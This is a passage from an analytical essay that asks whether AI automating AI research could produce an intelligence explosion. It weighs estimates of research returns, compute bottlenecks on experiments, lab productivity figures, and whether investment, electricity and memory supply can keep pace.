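If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, two researchers need three months for the second and four researchers need four and a half months for the third, so progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers, it needs a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. All the doublings, including the first, then fit into eight months. The pace stays constant when each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, which corresponds to an r of 1, and software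 accelerates by itself if r is above 1.

Most estimates of r compare the growth of efficiency in a field with the growth in its number of researchers. Eth and Davidson take most of theirs from Epoch AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists several more, including Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho's (2024) estimate for chess programs. The last column of the table assumes that AI does all the research and that its effort grows in proportion to the technology.

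| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Time for each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 15% longer |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | 1.1 | | 6% shorter |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | 18% shorter |
| Learning by trial and error, data needed | 1.6 | | 23% shorter |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 28% shorter |
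| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 | | 39% shorter |
| Transistors per chip, before 2015 | about 5 | | 43% shorter |

Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but by a much smaller margin than for chips. With an r of 1.4, each doubling of software takes 64 per cent more research than the last, compared with about 15 per cent more for transistor counts before 2015. The software loop runs faster than the chip loop, but a smaller problem in one part of it could bring r below 1.

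The estimates are also less independent than they look, because Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* and Eth and Davidson's report both draw heavily on the work of Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho. Davidson and Houlden use a central value of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and give a roughly 20 per cent chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than ten years of AI progress into less than one.

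The figure for image recognition also measures the fall in computing needed to train a system, whereas the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can support depends on the computing needed to run one. Eth and Davidson acknowledge this, and think that new abilities, which efficiency figures leave out, make an explosion more likely.

Progress could still be fast at first with r below 1. If the first doubling of software after full automation took a month and r were 0.83, the estimate for chess, software would improve about 160-fold in the first year and by a smaller factor each year after that. That first year could matter a great deal, even though progress would be slowing rather than accelerating.

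### Experiments and the fixed stock of chips

AI researchers rarely know in advance which ideas will work, so they have to test them, and the tests need chips. According to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's final training runs took only about 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024. The rest went on experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. The argument from finite resources therefore applies here too, because however many AI researchers a company had, they would all have to wait for the same chips.

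In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill give computing power about two thirds of the weight in AI research and researchers one third. If the two can replace each other moderately well (an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 1), doubling the researchers alone raises research effort by only 26 per cent. That cuts the effective return to about a third of its previous value, which puts their estimate below 1. Even the estimate of 1.89 for language models would fall to 0.63. Ho and Whitfill doubt that past data can settle the question and propose experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets.

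If σ is below 1, computing power also sets a ceiling on how fast research can go. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how companies respond when computing gets cheaper relative to salaries. A company that buys much more computing per researcher treats the two as substitutes, while one that hardly changes the mix needs both in fixed proportions.

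They got opposite answers from two ways of counting. When they counted all research computing, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that researchers can easily replace chips and would remove the bottleneck. When they counted experiments close in size to the largest models, they estimated it at −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but with a standard error of 0.18 the estimate is indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra chips, which would rule out the explosion. Which estimate applies depends on whether useful experiments have to be large.

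### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson answered the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Critics at Epoch AI had taken a σ of 0.7 from a study of labour and machinery in American manufacturing. Davidson calculated what such values would imply if researchers and computing power had equal weight, and asked whether the implications were believable. The right-hand column below shows his calculation repeated with Ho and Whitfill's weight of two thirds for computing power.

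| σ | Greatest possible speed-up, equal weights | Greatest possible speed-up, two thirds computing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 0.71 | 6-fold | 3-fold |
| 0.83 | 32-fold | 8-fold |
| 0.91 | 1,000-fold | 58-fold |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

Davidson finds a maximum speed-up below tenfold implausible and doubts one below thirtyfold. He argues that an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could design better experiments, stop bad ones early, and predict the results of large experiments from small ones. He therefore thinks σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1. This estimate is a judgement based on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers. The maximum speed-up also depends on the weights, and at σ = 0.83 it is 32-fold in his version but only eightfold in the other.

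He has other reasons to distrust the economic estimates. They come from settings where the ratio of workers to machines changed by a factor of about two, while an explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. A survey he cites asked eight AI researchers to imagine that everyone at their company was as good as its best employee. Their median guess was that progress would be six times as fast.

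His most important argument is that researchers are limited by the number of experiments they can run, rather than by chips themselves. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so both inputs grow together. In Ho and Whitfill's calculation, the effective return would then no longer be divided by three and would end up close to 1 again.

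A sceptic can reply that the experiments have to grow as the models do. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of experiments the world could run near the largest scale has fallen sharply over the past ten years. Algorithms kept improving anyway, which is good evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck. It is weaker evidence about a world with fixed chips, because total computing for research was growing quickly over the same period.

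Davidson estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that, despite the computing bottleneck, software alone could raise effective training computation 100,000-fold, or about 17 doublings, in less than a year. He expects the bottleneck to matter little at the start of an intelligence explosion but possibly a great deal later.

### Improvements that need larger models

Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) raised a different problem in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular inventions, then extrapolated the efficiency gains to the largest models. Tadepalli reports that they could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Inventions whose benefit depends on the size of the training run multiplied efficiency by 2,700. The rest, which would have helped at any size, multiplied it by only about 2.6.

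If that pattern holds, some of what people count as software progress came from making use of more chips. With a fixed stock of chips, the next invention of this kind would help much less. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which an algorithm helps only as far as there is enough computation to exploit it. In that case, capability stops improving soon after the supply of computation stops growing, however much the algorithms improve.

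They also suggest that the past may mislead here because companies were buying more chips every year, so their researchers looked for methods that work well on more chips. Testing other methods would have been less profitable. Researchers with a fixed stock would look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. Nobody knows how many such methods there are. Gundlach's result makes past efficiency gains a poor guide to progress with a fixed stock of chips, but it does not show that software would stop improving.

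### Is the loop already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to find out whether AI is already speeding up AI research enough to sustain an acceleration. Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 37 tests into one score. Their calculation has three inputs.

The first is the return to research, r, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency roughly triples each year, as do staff and experimental computing at leading laboratories. The second is the link between efficiency and capability. Across models, doubling training computation adds about 4.5 points to the ECI, and they assume doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same.

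The third input, which nobody has measured properly, is how much research effort rises with each point. If r is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last. Progress therefore slows unless the 4.5 points gained with each doubling at least double research effort, which works out at about 15 per cent per point.

To see whether AI has reached this threshold, they compared two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with Anthropic's first coding agent. Research effort would have had to rise almost twelvefold between the two models to meet the threshold. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, in a survey published with another model, Claude Mythos Preview. Over 16 points, a fourfold increase is about 9 per cent per point.

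Cunningham and colleagues think even this is very likely too high. The fourfold figure is the staff's own impression, and it covers only the work that people do, while research also needs chips. If people account for a third of research inputs, a fourfold gain in their productivity multiplies research effort by only 1.6, or 3 per cent per point. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported smaller gains, of 1.4 to 2 times.

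The threshold is itself uncertain. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list is tenfold a year when improvements after the initial training are included. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold 7 per cent, so the reported 9 per cent would exceed it. The threshold could also be higher, with r below 1, if research inputs are now growing much faster than before while efficiency still only triples each year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

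An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. According to the paper, each new point should be worth more than the last, since early language models didn't help researchers. The paper finds that the loop has been too weak so far but has been getting stronger.

One way to reach the threshold is to run far more copies of a good model. Older estimates imply that a one-point gain in ECI is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies. If the figure is 30 per cent, companies would have to spend about half of their research budgets on running AI researchers before the loop sustained itself. If it is 15 per cent, even the whole budget would fall just short. Nobody outside the companies knows what share they spend on this now, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is low.

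They also cite a test in which METR had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers use for a public speed contest. People need about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1 per cent gain. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but after a few thousand dollars they found almost nothing more. The agents' results come from a single run on one narrow task. Still, they are the kind of results one would expect if present models can find the obvious improvements but not the less obvious ones.

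AI may also improve only part of the system. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until it reaches a part that AI cannot help with. They think progress would probably accelerate first in tasks where a program can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics.

### Two conditions for an explosion

Tadepalli objects to treating research effort as one quantity. In the standard equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. He points out that if that were true, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

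His model therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work it can do with a given amount of computing. An explosion needs both. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still require people limit the pace of research. If it only learns new tasks, the same chips are spread over more work, and the number of AI researchers doesn't grow.

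Each kind of progress has its own return, which has to exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli combines four estimates into a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year, so the return, which is the ratio of the two growth rates, is 1.07.

He measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that an AI completes half the time. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling lets AI take over 60 per cent of the work that people still do. These figures give a return of 3.45. He then draws 200,000 combinations of inputs from the ranges he considers plausible.

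| | Central estimate | 95% range | Share of simulations in which the condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both above 1 (an explosion) | | | 49% |

The 49 per cent is the share of Tadepalli's simulated combinations that meet both conditions, and different ranges would give a different share. He says the figure is not the probability of an explosion. In 37 per cent of the simulations only efficiency falls short, and in 7 per cent only capability does.

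His estimate of the capability return looks high, but it rests on little data. Only 15 of the tasks behind it take people longer than four hours, and none takes longer than 18.5, while research projects last weeks or months. If he fits his curve to all tasks longer than one hour, the return drops from 3.45 to about 1.4.

Whether efficiency gains lead to an explosion depends almost entirely on how fast the computation needed to run AI at a fixed level of performance falls. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produce an explosion, while 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth do. Tadepalli combines four estimates, giving a weight of one sixth to Gundlach's figure for gains that do not depend on scale. Using only Gundlach's figure would give an efficiency return of about 0.1, and leaving it out would give about 1.26.

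His model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and for training new models, and includes chips only as the means of running AI researchers. Counting experimental computing as a research input would lower the efficiency return to about 0.8 and the capability return to about 2.6, so the first condition would fail. The 49 per cent is therefore how often AI labour would be enough if nothing else limited progress. On the other hand, the model counts research judgement much better than any person's only as extra efficiency, and it assumes that AI never automates research completely.

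### Why the two calculations differ

The two results appear to conflict because they concern AI's contribution to research effort at different times. Their returns to software research are similar, at 1 and 1.07. Cunningham and colleagues compare the help that researchers say they get from AI with the help an acceleration would need now. Tadepalli asks what will eventually happen if AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks at the recent rate.

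Both could be right. In the earlier chip research example, where machines began with 5 per cent of the work, growth slowed for about five years and then accelerated. Software could behave in the same way, so falling short of the threshold in 2026 is weak evidence about whether AI will meet it after automating most of the work. But with a return so close to 1, growth might accelerate only slowly even after full automation. At 1.07, each doubling would take only about 4 per cent less time than the one before.

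### What the laboratories have measured

Anthropic has published the most figures on how much AI speeds up AI research. Its *When AI builds itself* (2026) claims that AI models are improving at an accelerating rate. Cunningham and colleagues cite several of the paper's figures. The number of lines of code each engineer adds to Anthropic's programs per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models from 2025.

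Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since a programmer with an AI agent can easily produce more code than a task needs. Code has also multiplied outside the laboratories. Sunehag reports that GitHub, where programmers store their work, recorded 7.38 billion saved changes in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. The comparison of research decisions is more relevant, because choosing what to try next is one of the skills AI might lack.

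For Anthropic's newest measurement, from September 2026, Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright sorted the company's model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and used Anthropic's own models to rate how far AI had automated each. By their count, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

The share has risen very quickly, but it implies a gain of only about 35 per cent. That is how much more people would get done if AI did 26 per cent of the work without taking any of their time, and they spent all of it on the rest. Claude also helps with work it does not lead, so the full effect is larger, but it would have to be much larger to match the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

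Self-reports are a weak basis for such a figure. METR tested the effect directly in early 2025, when 16 experienced developers completed 246 programming tasks that had been randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. The tasks done with AI took longer. Models have improved a great deal since then, but nobody has published the kind of comparable experiment inside a leading laboratory that Cunningham and colleagues ask for.

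In *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, Marcus argues that Anthropic has shown only faster coding, entirely under human control, and that human-level AI will need new ideas. Todd thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress by much. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, expects far more. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he puts the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60 per cent. Such automation would not by itself guarantee that progress would accelerate.

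Todd notes that benchmark scores would be the clearest evidence of an acceleration, and Epoch AI has found a faster trend in its index. But that trend began in early 2024, about a year before Anthropic released its coding agent, so AI systems doing research can hardly have caused it. Staff and computing power at the laboratories were roughly tripling every year at the time. *More compute -> people run more experiments -> higher chance to discover better algorithms*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that exponential growth in chips speeds up progress without making a software explosion any more likely. As long as companies keep buying chips at this rate, a faster rise in benchmark scores cannot show how quickly AI would improve through software alone.

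## Whether the economy can pay for the growing inputs

AI developers have gained most of their extra computing power by spending more. Since 2020, the computation used to train a leading language model has grown fivefold a year and the cost of training 3.5-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If budgets had stayed flat, computation would have grown only about 1.4-fold a year (5 ÷ 3.5).

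### How much of the growth came from spending

Computing power is the money spent multiplied by the price-performance of the hardware, so the contributions of the two are easiest to compare in doublings. Fivefold annual growth in computing power is 2.3 doublings a year, and higher spending accounted for 1.8 of them, or 78 per cent.

The same division can be applied to whole machines and to the industry. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months while their hardware cost rose 1.9-fold a year. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of all AI chips sold has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and that their performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023.

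| | Computing power per year | Spending per year | Computing power per dollar per year | Share of doublings due to spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training of leading language models | 5-fold | 3.5-fold | 1.4-fold | 78% |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 2.5-fold | 1.9-fold | 1.3-fold | 69% |
| All AI chips sold | 2.5-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.5-fold | 57% |

The last row is the least certain, because Epoch AI puts the yearly gain in performance per dollar at 36 to 66 per cent. Spending's share could therefore be from 45 to 66 per cent.

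Its quarterly estimates also allow a more direct calculation. In 2025 dollars, purchases of the 24 chips it covers totalled about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025. A dollar bought 23 per cent more performance in 2024 than the year before, and 91 per cent more in 2025. Higher spending thus accounted for about 85 per cent of the growth in total performance purchased in 2024, but only 43 per cent in 2025, when buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Over the two years, its share was about two thirds.

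Higher density explains little of the jump in 2025, since TSMC makes Blackwell chips on a refined version of the process it used for the H100. At the current pace, density doubles about every ten years, or 0.1 doublings a year. Even if every gain in density made computing cheaper by the same percentage, density would account for less than a twentieth of the growth in training computation.

Proponents can use these numbers to argue that a forecast based on density would have been badly wrong, because computing for AI kept growing very fast while density almost stalled. Sceptics can answer that the industry is again using exponentially growing resources to make exponential progress, and that those resources are growing much faster than before. Research effort on chips grew by about 7 per cent a year under Moore's law, whereas the cost of training has grown by 250 per cent a year.

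Arithmetic speed may understate the contribution of better hardware, though. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, also need fast memory and connections between chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that, on a measure that includes these, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. If that continues, a given budget will buy many more AI researchers each year than the figures for chip performance suggest.

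### What companies are spending and earning

The largest buyers are Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 at over $210 billion, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, compared with about $410 billion in 2025 and $250 billion in 2024. Some of this pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud services, but AI accounts for most of the increase.

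Until recently, the four companies could easily pay for this out of their earnings. In the first nine months of 2025, their operations brought in $144 billion more than they invested. In the same months of 2026, their operations brought in $498 billion and they invested $496.7 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. Alphabet and Meta had stopped buying back their own shares, after spending over $66 billion on buybacks a year earlier.

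Further growth on this scale needs outside money. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that these four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that capital spending by the largest data-centre operators could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, leaving them with a negative cash flow of about $163 billion. Spending would then be at most 60 per cent higher than in 2026, so even this forecast implies slower growth.

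The AI laboratories rent much of this equipment. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It estimates that this spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. OpenAI had committed to about $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI.

Their revenue has also grown very fast. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue (the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled to a full year) rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026, and that OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February. Later figures are unconfirmed. Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic above $65 billion at the end of July, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI near $70 billion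 in September.

If both reports are right, the two companies together earn about $135 billion a year. The four large technology companies will have invested about $1.4 trillion from 2024 to 2026. To recover that over five years, they would need about $280 billion a year, plus enough to cover electricity, staff and interest. This comparison overstates the shortfall, because buildings last longer than five years and the equipment also earns money from advertising and other cloud customers. Even so, much of the investment depends on revenue that AI has yet to produce.

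Investors have bet on that revenue. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. The largest part was $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. A separate company borrowed the money, bought the chips and leased them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments service the debt.

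Most lenders had protection in case Anthropic stopped paying. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, backed $30 billion of the debt. The largest protected portion pays 5.75 per cent interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5 per cent. The protected lenders also get their money back first, which explains part of the difference.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing for frontier AI. The evidence supports this for the next year or two but is weaker for the longer term, because the financing scheme relies on the credit of a few suppliers that also profit from the boom. The companies behind the scheme hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the prices of the Anthropic deal, the chips and buildings for 20 gigawatts would cost roughly $900 billion, and no supplier could easily guarantee most of that.

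### Shortages of electricity and memory

Money does not always buy computing power promptly. The world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s in January 2026 and needed over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI compared AI's total power capacity that month to New York State's peak demand of around 30 gigawatts. The larger figure presumably includes cooling and other data-centre equipment.

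A constant draw of 30 gigawatts would use about 260 terawatt-hours a year, a little under 1 per cent of the world's electricity. The power needs of leading AI supercomputers have doubled every year. If the power needs of all AI computing grew at that rate from 30 gigawatts, they would reach 10 per cent of the world's electricity within about three and a half years.

The shortage is already noticeable locally, because a data centre needs a suitable site and a large grid connection. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. New power stations and transmission lines often take longer. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late.

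Memory is scarce too. AI chips need stacks of fast memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make in large quantities. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that customers had already reserved its entire output for 2026. In December, Micron said it would stop selling memory to consumers so that it could supply larger customers. Memory makers can build more factories, but until those open, some of the extra spending raises prices instead of buying more computing power.

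### How long spending could keep growing

World output is about $120 trillion a year, so the four companies' planned spending for 2026 is about 0.6 per cent of it. Their spending is rising by about 78 per cent a year. The table shows how many years from 2026 this growth could continue before their spending reached larger shares of world output. The first two columns assume that world output grows by 5 per cent a year in money terms, and the last assumes that AI raises this to 20 per cent.

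| Share of world output | Spending grows 78% a year | Spending grows 40% a year | Spending grows 78%, output 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 year | 2 years | 1 year |
| 2% | 2 years | 4 years | 3 years |
| 5% | 4 years | 7 years | 5 years |
| 10% | 5 years | 10 years | 7 years |
| 100% | 10 years | 18 years | 13 years |

None of the smaller shares is a firm limit. The world invests about a quarter of its output in all buildings and equipment, so 10 per cent of output would be two fifths of all investment. The United States spent roughly 40 per cent of its output on the Second World War at the peak. Investors might accept a similar share if the returns were high enough, though they seem unlikely to do so on the hope of later revenue.

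The last column matters for the argument that AI will pay for itself. Growth of 20 per cent a year would be unprecedented for the world economy, but it would delay the 10 per cent mark by less than two years. Output would have to grow by 78 per cent a year for spending to keep rising at that rate without taking a larger share.

Individual companies will reach their limits sooner. If OpenAI's spending on computing tripled every year from $50 billion in 2026, it would reach $1.35 trillion in 2029. A training run that cost $1 billion would cost $150 billion after four years of 3.5-fold growth. One developer's computing can grow faster than the industry's for a while if it takes a larger share of existing chips, but only until it uses all of them. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so there is room for this.

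### The case that growth must slow

Once spending on computing stops growing as a share of the economy, computing power can grow only as fast as performance per dollar and economic output combined. If performance per dollar keeps rising 49 per cent a year and real output 3 per cent, the computing power sold each year will double about every 20 months instead of every nine. A slowdown may already have begun. New capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

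The effect on AI would be smaller than the effect on computing. Cunningham and colleagues assume that each doubling of computation or efficiency adds 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. At that rate, fivefold growth in computation and threefold growth in efficiency each year should raise the index by 17 or 18 points a year, somewhat more than the 14 points that Epoch AI measures. If training computation grew only 1.5-fold a year, the gain would fall to about 10 points. It would fall further if fewer experiments slowed the progress of algorithms.

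In a 2026 discussion of his essays on AI and computation, Ord said he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". His earlier work on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, gives a reason. He concluded from OpenAI's published charts that a model needs about 10,000 times as much of this training to improve as much as it would by thinking 100 times as long about each problem.

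Companies could accept this poor return while reinforcement learning was a small part of a model's cost, because a tenfold increase added little to the total. Once reinforcement learning makes up half of the cost, another tenfold increase makes the whole model 5.5 times as expensive. Having the model think for longer avoids that cost, but users pay for the extra thinking every time they run the model.

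Ord's argument explains why a period of cheap gains might end, and his date fits the growing need to borrow. But the argument depends on the training methods of 2024 and 2025, and a more efficient method would change the calculation. The index also showed no clear slowdown by November 2026.

The economist Charles Jones doubts that AI will enlarge the economy quickly enough to pay for the growing inputs. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), he and Christopher Tonetti divide production into many tasks, some done by machines and some by people. They estimate that machines in the United States have improved at least five percentage points a year faster than the other sources of productivity they measure. Automating a task helps mainly because it moves the task from workers who improve slowly to machines that improve fast.

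But the tasks depend on one another, so those that remain hard to automate, which Jones and Tonetti call weak links, hold back the rest. In their model, automation makes growth accelerate for decades, but output is only 4 per cent higher in 2040 and 19 per cent higher in 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration.

The gains are so small because tasks are poor substitutes for one another. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is ½ and AI does a fifth of the economy's work at no cost, output rises by 25 per cent. If AI does half of the work, output doubles. Investment in AI could then double without taking a larger share of output, but that would cover only about 15 months of growth in investment at the recent rate.

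This forecast's weak point is its reliance on the record of past automation. Earlier machines took over one kind of task at a time, and engineers had to redesign them for the next. An AI system that could learn most jobs would take over the remaining tasks much faster. The forecast would then be far too low, unless the physical tasks still needed people.

### The case that AI can pay for its own growth

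Those who expect AI to pay for its own growing inputs point to another feedback loop. More capable AI raises economic output, which pays for more chips, data and research, and these make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their models and note that it could relieve bottlenecks in AI research. For example, a shortage of computing power for experiments matters less if the economy can afford more chips.

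Anthropic's finances look like a small version of the loop. Its annualized revenue grew fivefold in about five months, faster than its spending on computing, so customers were paying for a growing share of its expansion. But revenue can grow without an equal gain in economic output. When a company buys AI in place of other software or staff, Anthropic's sales rise by the full amount, but the economy gains only to the extent that the work becomes cheaper or better.

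The loop also depends on which of AI's capabilities improve. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimizing the programs that train AI, from broad ones that are valuable across the economy. AI's progress on narrow tasks could accelerate without raising economic output much, in which case it would not earn the money for more chips.

The model by Davidson and colleagues combines this economic loop with the technological loops through which research sectors improve one another. Growth keeps accelerating if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

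A simplified case shows how the loops combine. Suppose the number of AI researchers is proportional to algorithmic efficiency, to the price-performance of chips and to spending on chips, and that this spending is a constant share of output. All human and physical inputs stay fixed, and σ is 1. Growth then accelerates if

(software automation × software return) + (chip automation × chip return) + AI's share of production > 1

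Automation here means the share of the research that AI does, and the returns are the value of r in each field. Each of the three terms gives the effect of a 1 per cent rise in the number of AI researchers through one of the loops. If AI does all software research and r is 0.83, the rise eventually makes software 0.83 per cent more efficient. Better chips and higher output add their own percentages. If the total is above 1 per cent, the next round starts with a larger increase than the last.

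| Software return, fully automated | Chip return | Automation outside software | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 5 | none | 0.83 |
| 0.83 | 5 | 5% | 0.83 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 1.13 |
| 0.83 | 2 | 5% | 0.83 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.98 |
| 1.07 | 2 | 5% | 1.07 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 1.22 |

The value of 0.83 comes from chess programs and 1.07 from Tadepalli's estimate for AI. The chip return of 5 is based on transistor counts before 2015, and 2 is a more cautious figure based on price-performance. A loop that is too weak on its own can succeed if the others add a little. Chips contribute more than their 5 per cent automation suggests, because each unit of chip research has historically brought large gains. If the recent slowdown in chip progress lasts, they will contribute less.

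In the simulation that produces a singularity within six years, Davidson and colleagues make similar assumptions, including 5 per cent automation outside software. They assume that software research is fully automated and do not predict when that will happen. Even if AI did 26 per cent of all software research, the share that Anthropic reports for Claude, the software term in the last row of the table would be only about 0.3, and the sum would be well below 1.

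The economic loop contributes only 0.05 in these examples, so it matters mostly when the technological loops are already close to the threshold. If AI took over enough ordinary work to raise its share of production from 5 to 30 per cent, the economic loop would contribute 0.3, as much as all software research does at today's level of automation.

In the model by Davidson and colleagues, σ determines how fast automation has to spread to overcome bottlenecks. When σ is ½ and people still do 10 per cent of the work, effort can rise at most tenfold. For this ceiling to double every year, the share of work that only people can do has to halve every year, falling from 10 per cent to below 0.1 per cent in seven years.

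Jones and Tonetti expect a much slower pace, which is why they forecast a slow acceleration from a similar feedback loop. Both models allow growth to speed up as machines take over more tasks. Their forecasts differ mainly because Jones and Tonetti assume AI takes over tasks at about the rate earlier machines did, while the other model starts after AI has taken over all of software research. Evidence on how quickly AI learns the tasks it still cannot do would be more useful for choosing between them than better data on past growth.

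The economic loop is also slower than the software loop. A company that earns more can rent spare chips within days, but the industry as a whole has to build data centres, power stations and memory factories. If each round of investment takes two years, only about three rounds fit into the six-year simulation.
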